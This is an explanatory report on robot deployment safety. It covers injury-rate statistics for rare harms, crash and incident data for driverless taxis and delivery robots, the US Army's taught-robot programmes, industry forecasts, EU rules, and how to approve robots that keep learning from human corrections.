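The review identifies ten of the 20 studies as pilots with fewer than 25 participants and five as larger. None of the five larger studies had participants representative of the robot's intended users. Five studies measured satisfaction and five mental workload, but only one measured perceived safety and only one measured trust. Four studies focused on robot actions that affect safety, such as collisions.

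The criteria explain part of this. A study had to use feedback from real people, not simulated teachers, to train a robot for a physical task, and had to measure effects on both the robot and the people. The search terms also left out most work on learning from demonstrations alone, and the date range excluded TAMER and the original COACH. Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed studies that use other terms or appear only in other databases.

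The review shows that researchers rarely train a robot on people's feedback and then check whether people feel safer around it. More than one study has asked whether people feel safe around a taught robot, however. For example, fourteen people rated how safe they felt near a robot running the policy cloned from SCAND, but that policy learned from demonstrations, not feedback.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

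Even a much larger user study couldn't tell the hospital team how often its robot would injure somebody. Suppose every encounter has the same probability p of causing an injury, independently of the others. The probability of n encounters without an injury is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−np)

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

exp(−np) = 0.05

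np = ln 20 ≈ 3

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 encounters without an injury, the team can say only that the risk is probably under one in 1,000 per encounter. At 200 encounters a day, that could still mean an injury every five days. To support a claim of "under one in a million", the team would need 3 million encounters without an injury, which would take one robot 41 years or a fleet of 50 about ten months.

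Laboratory trials are far too small for this. Shiba and colleagues' 42 participants each met the robot nine times, or 378 encounters in all. Even if nobody was hurt, the upper bound on the injury rate would be about one in 126 encounters. The approximation fails for very small samples, such as SALSA's five trials on a real robot without a collision. For those trials, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45% on the collision rate.

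If one injury occurs, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and the team would need about 4.7 million encounters to support the same one-in-a-million claim.

Treating the crossings as independent also tends to overstate the evidence. Three thousand crossings past the same few nurses, who have learned to keep out of the way, are much weaker evidence than 3,000 crossings past strangers. Retraining the robot overnight changes its policy, so yesterday's encounters are weaker evidence about today's robot. The team can measure near-misses much sooner than injuries because they are more common, but it would have to assume a ratio of near-misses to injuries to estimate the injury rate.

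### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis provide the most data on machines with partly learned behavior moving near people. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crash rates with human drivers' rates in the same areas, adjusting for where in each city its cars drive most.

By this comparison, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. They had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, while human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance.

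They had no serious-injury crashes in three areas. For each of these areas, the 3/n rule gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the serious-injury crash rate. Rates in the table are per million miles.

| Area | Driverless miles | Upper bound on Waymo's rate | Human drivers' rate | Crashes expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 | 10.1 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 | 3.6 |
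| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 | 1.9 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence of a lower rate, while Austin's is borderline. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over that distance, so a count of zero could easily be luck.

Waymo produced these figures itself, but it took the crash data from reports that it must file with the federal road-safety regulator, and it publishes the data for others to check. One adjustment favours Waymo, which raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of such crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human one.

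An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a similar reduction in injuries. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 68% for all crashes serious enough that a person would typically report them to the police, and it ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample there was small.

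The institute couldn't calculate crash rates for other companies because they must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Without the mileage, no one can tell whether a fleet is safer than human drivers.

Both studies compare self-driving cars with all human drivers, including drunk and drowsy ones. A car could beat that average and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it can't compare its crash rates with those of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

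The crash rates also cover the whole car, so they can't show how much of the safety comes from learned behaviour rather than sensors, maps or hand-written rules. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, to match how police record human crashes, so the comparison would leave out a pedestrian who jumped back from the car and fell without touching it. That omission is small on a road but serious in a hospital, where a frail visitor could break a hip dodging a robot. The hospital team should log falls and frights as well as contacts.

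### Pavement delivery robots

Delivery robots are closer to the hospital robot in speed and surroundings, but their records are much worse. The companies Coco and Serve run them in Chicago under a city pilot programme. According to CBS News, the programme's permits require the companies to report injuries to the city.

Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, a reprinted *Chicago Tribune* article, says the two companies reported a handful of safety incidents in the city in 2025, over nearly 30,000 miles of pavement. In one case, a man tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and said he needed stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve said he had walked away with no visible marks, though it later processed a claim for him.

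If that was the year's only injury, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 1 to 190 per million miles. This isn't comparable with Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, because a robot on a busy pavement passes many more people per mile than a car does, and at a much lower speed. A better comparison would be how often pedestrians trip over bicycles, bins and each other on the same pavements, but the companies' figures include nothing like that.

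Residents describe a far larger problem than the companies do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that a petition against Chicago's robots had more than 4,300 signatures and over 1,000 entries in its incident field. People who sign the petition already dislike the robots, and an entry could describe anything from an injury to an annoyance. But the companies may never hear about someone who stepped into the road to get around a robot and walked on. The true number of incidents is probably between the two counts, and neither count is reliable enough to calculate an incident rate.

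Injuries have occurred elsewhere too. The OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, mentions a cyclist who suffered a head injury and a broken collarbone, but it doesn't give the robots' mileage.

In March 2026, a Serve robot and a Coco robot each shattered a glass bus shelter in Chicago within a few days. Serve said all three of its robot's sensor systems had missed the glass, according to AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics delivery robot*. Coco said its crash was the first of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries. Serve then changed its software to slow the robots near bus shelters, as GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* reports. This hand-written rule addresses a known hazard but doesn't cover glass elsewhere.

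It is hard to judge taught behaviour from these incidents. CBS News reports that Serve's robots, unlike Coco's, routinely drive themselves, and that people monitoring the robots can step in. A crash could therefore result from a learned policy, a hand-written rule, a sensor or a remote operator, and the public reports rarely identify which.

People also treat these robots in ways that laboratory participants seldom do. City records for 2025 include a Coco robot recovered from a canal in July and three Serve robots found flipped over in December, one of which had been making a delivery.

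### Humanoids and warehouse robots

There appears to be no public injury rate for humanoids working among people, let alone one with a comparison group. Most of the studies in Sárosi's review concern physical safety, but they cover ways to prevent harm, such as better collision avoidance, rather than how many injuries occur in service.

Experiments with humanoids can measure trust much more easily than injury. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), 50 people talked and made decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid. When the researchers made it interrupt people or push illogical suggestions, people trusted it less and took its advice less often, whether or not it used gestures and eye contact. Because the researchers chose when the robot would make mistakes, the study shows how people respond to them but not how often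 a taught humanoid makes them.

Warehouse robots have been in service for much longer, but often with people kept out of their way. Stratton and colleagues note that concerns about safety and efficiency still prevent people and robots from moving freely in the same areas. A low injury rate in such a warehouse would mostly be evidence that the separation works. To judge how the robots behave near people, a researcher would need to know how many hours the robots spent in shared areas, how much of their movement was taught, and which injuries involved a robot.

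## Judge when the robot is ready for wide use

Good test results don't settle whether the delivery robot can work without its minder. That depends on where it will work and who will be around it, so it helps to divide deployment into three stages:

1. Supervised pilot: a person watches the robot the whole time, on the spot or by video, and can take over.
2. Unsupervised work in restricted places: nobody watches continuously, but the operator controls who comes in and can train them.
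3. Unsupervised work among the general public or in homes: the robot meets children, frail people and people who have never seen it before.

An unsupervised robot may still get help, but after the first stage it must itself detect when it is in trouble, stop somewhere harmless and call someone.

A robot that can detect when it needs help costs much less to supervise. Suppose the delivery robot makes five crossings an hour and needs help with one in ten, as it did at the end of the nurse's illustrative ten hours. If each rescue takes three minutes, the robot needs 1.5 minutes of help an hour, so one operator could in principle look after 40 robots. But if the robot can't detect when it needs help, the operator has to watch it constantly and can look after only one or two.

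Even robots that do call for help sometimes call at the same time. If one person supports 20 robots and their problems are unrelated, two or more would need her at once about 9% of the time. Each robot therefore has to be harmless while it waits, which means, for example, not blocking a hospital corridor.

### Where robots are in late 2026

The table places five kinds of robot on this scale. The figures measure different things, so they can't be compared with each other.

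| Robots | Stage | Scale | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | 3, within chosen areas | 271.3 million miles by June 2026 (Waymo) | Advise the car remotely |
| Warehouse robots | 2 | Over a million at Amazon by mid-2025 | Maintain them and clear faults |
| Pavement delivery robots | 1, among the public | Nearly 30,000 miles in Chicago in 2025 | Monitor them, step in or drive |
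| Home humanoids | 1 | A small part of 50,000 to 82,000 humanoids of all kinds projected for 2026 | Take over unfamiliar chores |
| US Army equipment carriers | Before 1 | 624 ordered | Drive them by radio |

Driverless taxis are the furthest along. When a Waymo car's software can't resolve a situation, remote staff give it guidance, but the car still drives itself. Taxis have an easier social problem than the delivery robot, though, because lanes, signals and traffic law already settle most questions of who goes first on the road, and a coffee queue has none of these.

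In Chicago, staff still monitor Serve's pavement robots, and Coco's depend more on remote drivers, although pavement robots look like a stage 3 technology because nobody walks beside them. If a Coco robot waits politely for a wheelchair, a remote driver may have made it wait.

Many warehouse robots work apart from people, so the number in use is weak evidence of how a robot would behave in a corridor full of visitors. The total of roughly five million industrial robots in use is also weak evidence, because most of them, as Rachman and colleagues point out, are single-purpose machines that repeat one task.

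Humanoid robot shipments are growing quickly from a very low base. Rachman and colleagues put them at about 2,500 in 2024 and cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026, while Robotics & Automation News cites a projection of just over 50,000. These figures include robots that go to laboratories or work behind barriers. When the maker 1X began taking orders for its home humanoid in October 2025, it offered remote operators for chores the robot hadn't learned. This is a reasonable way to collect demonstrations, but a home robot that sometimes needs a stranger to watch through its cameras is still in a supervised pilot.

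The busiest ground robots near soldiers are probably Ukraine's. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Complete 112,000 Logistics and Evacuation Missions in 2026* attributes the total in its title to the country's defence ministry. Monthly missions rose from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). These figures only count missions, and the robots may have been driven remotely, so they don't show where the robots fall on the scale. They do show that armies will use robots well before anybody would call them mature. Without a supply robot at the front, a soldier has to do the job under fire, so even a robot that often gets stuck may be the better choice. Such a robot would be harder to justify in a hospital, where a porter with a trolley is cheap, safe and able to handle queues.

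### What became of the Army's taught robots

The US Army offers a rare chance to compare a plan for taught robots with what happened afterwards. Between 2018 and 2020, its research laboratory described soldiers teaching robots by driving them, praising them and taking over. One intended use was the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV), an uncrewed vehicle that would scout for and escort crewed ones. In *Army researchers teaching robots to be more reliable teammates for Soldiers* (Brady, 2018), laboratory researcher John Rogers explains that if conditions forced a soldier to drive a combat vehicle remotely, the vehicle could learn from that driving and handle similar conditions alone.

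The researchers tried parts of this at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base with a mock town. They sat away from the robot and saw only what it saw, as soldiers might in combat. AFCEA's *Improving Battle Buddy Bots* reports that the robot learned to stay on roads and off the grass after they drove it through a few short examples. The team had also trained a controller to move through crowds, using camera footage from a busy shopping mall, but the article gives no test results for it. Teaching by praise was further behind, as the laboratory had shown it only on an Atari game. Conant listed more video games and simulations as the next step.

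Rogers also said that after the robot reached its unit, a soldier who saw it do something unwanted would take the controls and drive it back to where it should be, and the robot would learn from that. AFCEA's *Technologies Come Together for Army Robots* describes a related experiment in which the researchers deliberately gave the robot bad instructions, then took over and corrected it. The robot changed its behaviour immediately.

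In 2017, John Fossaceca, one of the laboratory's scientists, predicted that robots would be working as soldiers' teammates in about 20 years (Lopez, 2017, *Army teaching robots to understand language*). Garrett Warnell, who worked on teaching by praise, wouldn't give a date for its use in the Army in The Daily Texan's *military teams of humans and robots arent too far from reality* (2018). Stuart Young, a programme manager, told AFCEA that some of the laboratory's navigation work would be in the first RCVs in 2028. Soldiers would drive the vehicles remotely at first, and the autonomy the Army wanted would follow in the next decade. He also admitted that there was "still a lot of brittleness" in the system.

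The RCV did not reach wide use. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) describes how a 2019 plan for light, medium and heavy versions was reduced to a single vehicle, which the first unit was due to receive in fiscal year 2028. In June 2024 the Army assessed off-road driving software, and an official concluded that industry was "nowhere near where people think". The Army's own autonomy software also had problems, and its leaders conceded that early vehicles could do only a few kinds of mission.

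In May 2025, a general told staff by email that development of the RCV would stop and that the future of its software was unknown. Textron had reportedly already won the competition to build it. Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition* quotes an Army source who objected to choosing a single supplier and paying almost $3 million per vehicle. Weak autonomy can't have helped, but the stated reasons were price and procurement. The cancellation isn't evidence that teaching by demonstration failed, because the vehicle never reached the point where soldiers could teach it in service.

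The Congressional Research Service saw the decision more as a shift to a cheaper approach than as an end to the idea. Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing New Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle Effort* reports that the Army asked companies about a successor, the Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle, in August 2025. IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy* gives a price cap of $650,000, less than a quarter of what the RCV would have cost. Some senators wanted to preserve the old programme's progress, and a committee proposed $19 million for six RCVs, according to Minadeo (2025) in *Senate authorizers still want the Army to buy six RCVs next year*.

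The Army did field a much simpler robot, the Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport (S-MET), an eight-wheeled carrier that hauls 1,000 pounds of equipment and that a soldier controls by radio (Tricomo, 2024, *Army Announces Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport Inc. II Contract Awards*). The Army ordered 624 for $162.4 million, or about $260,000 each (U.S. Army, *Robotic 'mules' set to modernize infantry brigade combat teams*). Researchers who surveyed S-MET users in 2025 found enough units with little experience of the robot that they needed a separate questionnaire for them (An, 2026, *Army Reserve researchers conduct comprehensive study to shape next generation robotic mule*). The number ordered therefore overstates how much soldiers have worked alongside it.

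The Army may buy up to 2,195 of the next version of the S-MET and plans to award a production contract in late fiscal year 2027. Tricomo's list of improvements includes a doubled payload, more electrical power, less noise and better reliability, but not an ability to learn from soldiers. In November 2026, Shephard's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options* still singled out the original S-MET as the notable progress in a field of cancelled and amended programmes.

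Commercial suppliers are now providing self-driving systems. *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the Army awarded three companies about $15.5 million to fit their systems to infantry vehicles, with soldiers due to evaluate the prototypes in May 2026. Meanwhile, the research laboratory has made progress with spoken instructions, and its robots understand and respond to natural language, according to the U.S. Army's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy*.

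Fossaceca's 20 years run until 2037, so his forecast could still come true. Young's 2028 date depended on a vehicle that is no longer available. The researchers needed only a handful of drives to teach a robot to follow a road edge, but the Army spent years on the vehicle, its price and its basic off-road driving. The hospital team can learn from what went wrong that quick teaching is of little use until the robot itself is reliable.

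### Forecasts and who makes them

In 2016, Marc Steinberg of the US Office of Naval Research described researchers teaching robots how to behave by showing them what to do, testing them and then critiquing them. He expected the work to take decades to mature, according to Government Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Navy Works on Teaching Robots How to Behave*. Two decades from then would be 2036. Steinberg had no robot to sell, but a research manager also has little to lose by predicting a distant date. He was speaking before large vision-language-action models existed, so the work may well mature sooner than he expected.

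More recent forecasts are about robots in general. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, now expects robots in our daily lives in 5 to 10 years. Rachman and colleagues quote him as saying that three years ago he would have answered probably not in his lifetime, and two years ago "Maybe 10 years". The recent change is smaller than it sounds, because "Maybe 10 years" in 2024 would have meant 2034, which falls within his current range of 2031 to 2036. Tan knows the technology well, but he also works for a company that develops models for robots. Robots could also be in daily life for years before they behave appropriately around people.

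The shortest forecast is even narrower in scope. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working without safety fences within 18 months, or by about April 2028. The estimate is the journalist's own, but he points to advance orders at Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and 1X, companies that all gain if customers believe it. A humanoid could meet this deadline without learning to work around people, by stopping or sitting down whenever anybody came near.

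Robotics & Automation News reports that Generative Bionics plans to test its humanoid in a working shipyard in early 2027 and expects to begin selling it between 2028 and 2030. These dates are the company's targets, and it has an obvious interest in investors and customers believing them.

Sceptics can have commercial interests too. Erikk Cass of iMerit, which sells data services to AI developers, argues that humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in collecting and learning from unexpected situations. Koetsier reports his view that a buyer can learn nothing about those situations from a polished demonstration. iMerit would benefit if robot makers decided they needed more data, although that doesn't make Cass wrong. Robot makers may also need less than ten years to catch up, since they can copy methods that car companies had to invent.

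Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, is more pessimistic about walking humanoids. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he advised people to stay at least three metres from a full-size one. He argued that nobody would certify such machines to share space with people until someone built a much safer kind of walking robot. He objects to the energy in a heavy machine that can fall, which teaching the robot to behave well would not remove. Brooks also co-founded Robust.AI, whose wheeled warehouse robots compete with humanoids for some of the same work.

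These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different milestones. Humanoids could be working without fences in a few warehouses by 2028 and still be rare in homes in 2036. Only Steinberg's forecast is about teaching robots to behave, and it is ten years old. So a forecast about robots in general isn't a good reason for the hospital team to expect that its own robot will soon be fit to cross a queue alone.

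### What sets the pace

Data on rare events is slow to collect. If a child runs out in front of the delivery robot once in 10,000 crossings, one robot making 200 crossings a day would encounter this every 50 days and need almost 14 years to record 100 examples. A fleet of 50 could do it in 100 days, but nobody should deploy 50 robots around children just to find out how they behave. In a supervised pilot, the fleet can collect examples while people are there to prevent injuries, and simulation can supply more.

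Koetsier also reports Cass's argument that homes are harder for robots than factories are, because homes have pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. A factory owner can remove many of these, but a robot maker can't ask a family to do so, and each home has its own rare events.

Reliability has to improve as fleets grow. If 82,000 humanoids each made 10,000 movements a day, they would make 820 million movements a day in total. At a rate of one dangerous error per billion movements, the fleet would make about 300 dangerous errors a year. An error rate that looks excellent in a pilot with ten robots can be unacceptable in a widely sold product.

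The supervised stage is expensive and can last a long time. A robot with its own full-time operator replaces no labour, so a company has a strong incentive to give each operator more robots before the robots are ready. The team can resist this by deciding in advance what would justify adding robots. For instance, it could require that the robot had called for help in at least 99% of the cases where the operator thought it needed some. How often operators take over is a bad measure on its own, since it also falls when they stop paying attention.

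Rough terrain limits the readiness of military vehicles more than their behavior around people does. In 2020, when the Army Research Laboratory announced its method of tuning a planner from one person's driving, it acknowledged that off-road environments were still too challenging for the best autonomous navigation. Four years later, the official said much the same about the RCV software.

### Laws and standards

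On 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006. It has special rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that changes through machine learning. If the part that changes performs a safety function, such as detecting people and stopping, the manufacturer must have an independent body assess it. It is unclear whether this includes a network that the manufacturer trained once and then froze.

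The regulation also covers several matters from earlier stages of the hospital team's work. A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Manufacturers must consider the psychological stress of working near a machine as well as the risk of contact. Where relevant, an autonomous machine must respond to people appropriately and communicate what it is about to do. These requirements are close to comfort and legibility in the list from Francis and colleagues. But the regulation sets no score a robot must reach, so the team would still need its own tests with people to show that the robot complies.

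The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on AI that serves as a safety component in products needing independent assessment. Those duties were scheduled to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028. A manufacturer should plan for the machinery rules first, because they take effect sooner and cover the whole robot.

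Standards give engineers more detail than laws do. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants that fetch and carry. It predates the large learned models that now control some of these machines. ISO is planning another standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. It would address the problem of switching off a machine that falls over without power, but because it is for industrial robots, it wouldn't by itself settle what a humanoid must do in a kitchen. In December 2026, Robotics & Automation News reported that international safety standards specifically for humanoids were still in development.

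The missing standards don't necessarily stop a manufacturer from selling a robot. The manufacturer can argue that the robot meets the law, but it has to devise its own tests, and a cautious hospital may not accept them. Physical limits are much easier to standardise than manners. A laboratory can measure the force of a bump with a sensor, but finding out whether a robot seems rude when it crosses someone's path requires a trial with several dozen people in a corridor.

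### Approving a robot that keeps learning

Approval normally applies to a fixed design. If the nurse corrects the delivery robot and it retrains overnight, the next day's robot differs slightly from the one that passed the tests. In 2019, the US Defense Innovation Board noted the difficulty of continually certifying that systems that keep learning don't learn behaviour outside their intended use.

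The Army's approach was to have the robot estimate its own competence. The U.S. Army's *Army robots get driver education for difficult tasks* (2020) announced a three-year project with the University of Texas at Austin, starting in simulation and moving by mid-2022 to a Warthog, a larger vehicle than the Husky. Craig Lennon, an Army researcher, gave the example of a robot that had never crossed a river with a particular load. During rehearsal, a soldier would find a river in a friendly area and drive the robot across by remote control, repeating this until the system could give assurance that it had learned to cross safely and by the approved procedure.

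This idea is attractive because the soldier would know what the robot could do before relying on it, but a handful of crossings alone can't provide much assurance. To be 95% confident that the robot succeeds at least nine times in ten, she would need to see 29 successful crossings in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. For 99 times in 100, she would need 299. The rest of the assurance has to come from what engineers already know about the robot, such as how deep it can wade. The robot's confidence is also an estimate from its training, and it could be badly wrong at a river whose bed differs from those it trained on.

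The simplest alternative is to stop the robot from learning between approved versions. It still records corrections in service, but the team retrains it only once a month, say, and repeats the full set of tests before releasing the update. The team can first run the new policy in the background while the old one controls the robot, and look at where their actions differ. As with any replay, this can't show how people would react to the new policy, so a minder should return for the first few days after each update. One drawback is that the nurse's corrections can take a month to have any effect.

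A second option lets the robot learn immediately, but only within limits the team has tested. The nurse's corrections might adjust the robot's crossing speed between 0.1 and 0.2 metres per second, its waiting time between 2 and 10 seconds, and its stopping point between 0.5 and 1.0 metres from the queue. The team can test all eight combinations of the extremes, plus some in between, before the robot enters service. The safety filter stays frozen. This works well for a geometric planner with a few adjustable settings, but not for a network with billions of parameters, where nobody knows which combinations are extreme.

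European law favours planned changes of this kind. Under the AI Act as adopted, a provider doesn't need a new assessment for changes it specified in advance and documented at the first one. The Machinery Regulation similarly treats a change as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't plan for it and it adds danger that requires new protection. Anyone who makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A hospital that retrained its robot beyond the planned limits could therefore become responsible for certifying it.

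For the coffee queue, the team could combine the two options. The robot would adjust its speed, waiting time and stopping point within tested limits as the nurse corrected it, and all other changes would come in the monthly update. The team should also keep every old version so it can revert if visitors start complaining. The robot could start working unsupervised at night in a staff-only corridor, where it meets a few trained people, while a minder stays with it at the coffee counter during the day. If it behaves well at night for a year, the team will have good evidence of how it behaves in quiet corridors, but hardly any of how it behaves around queues.
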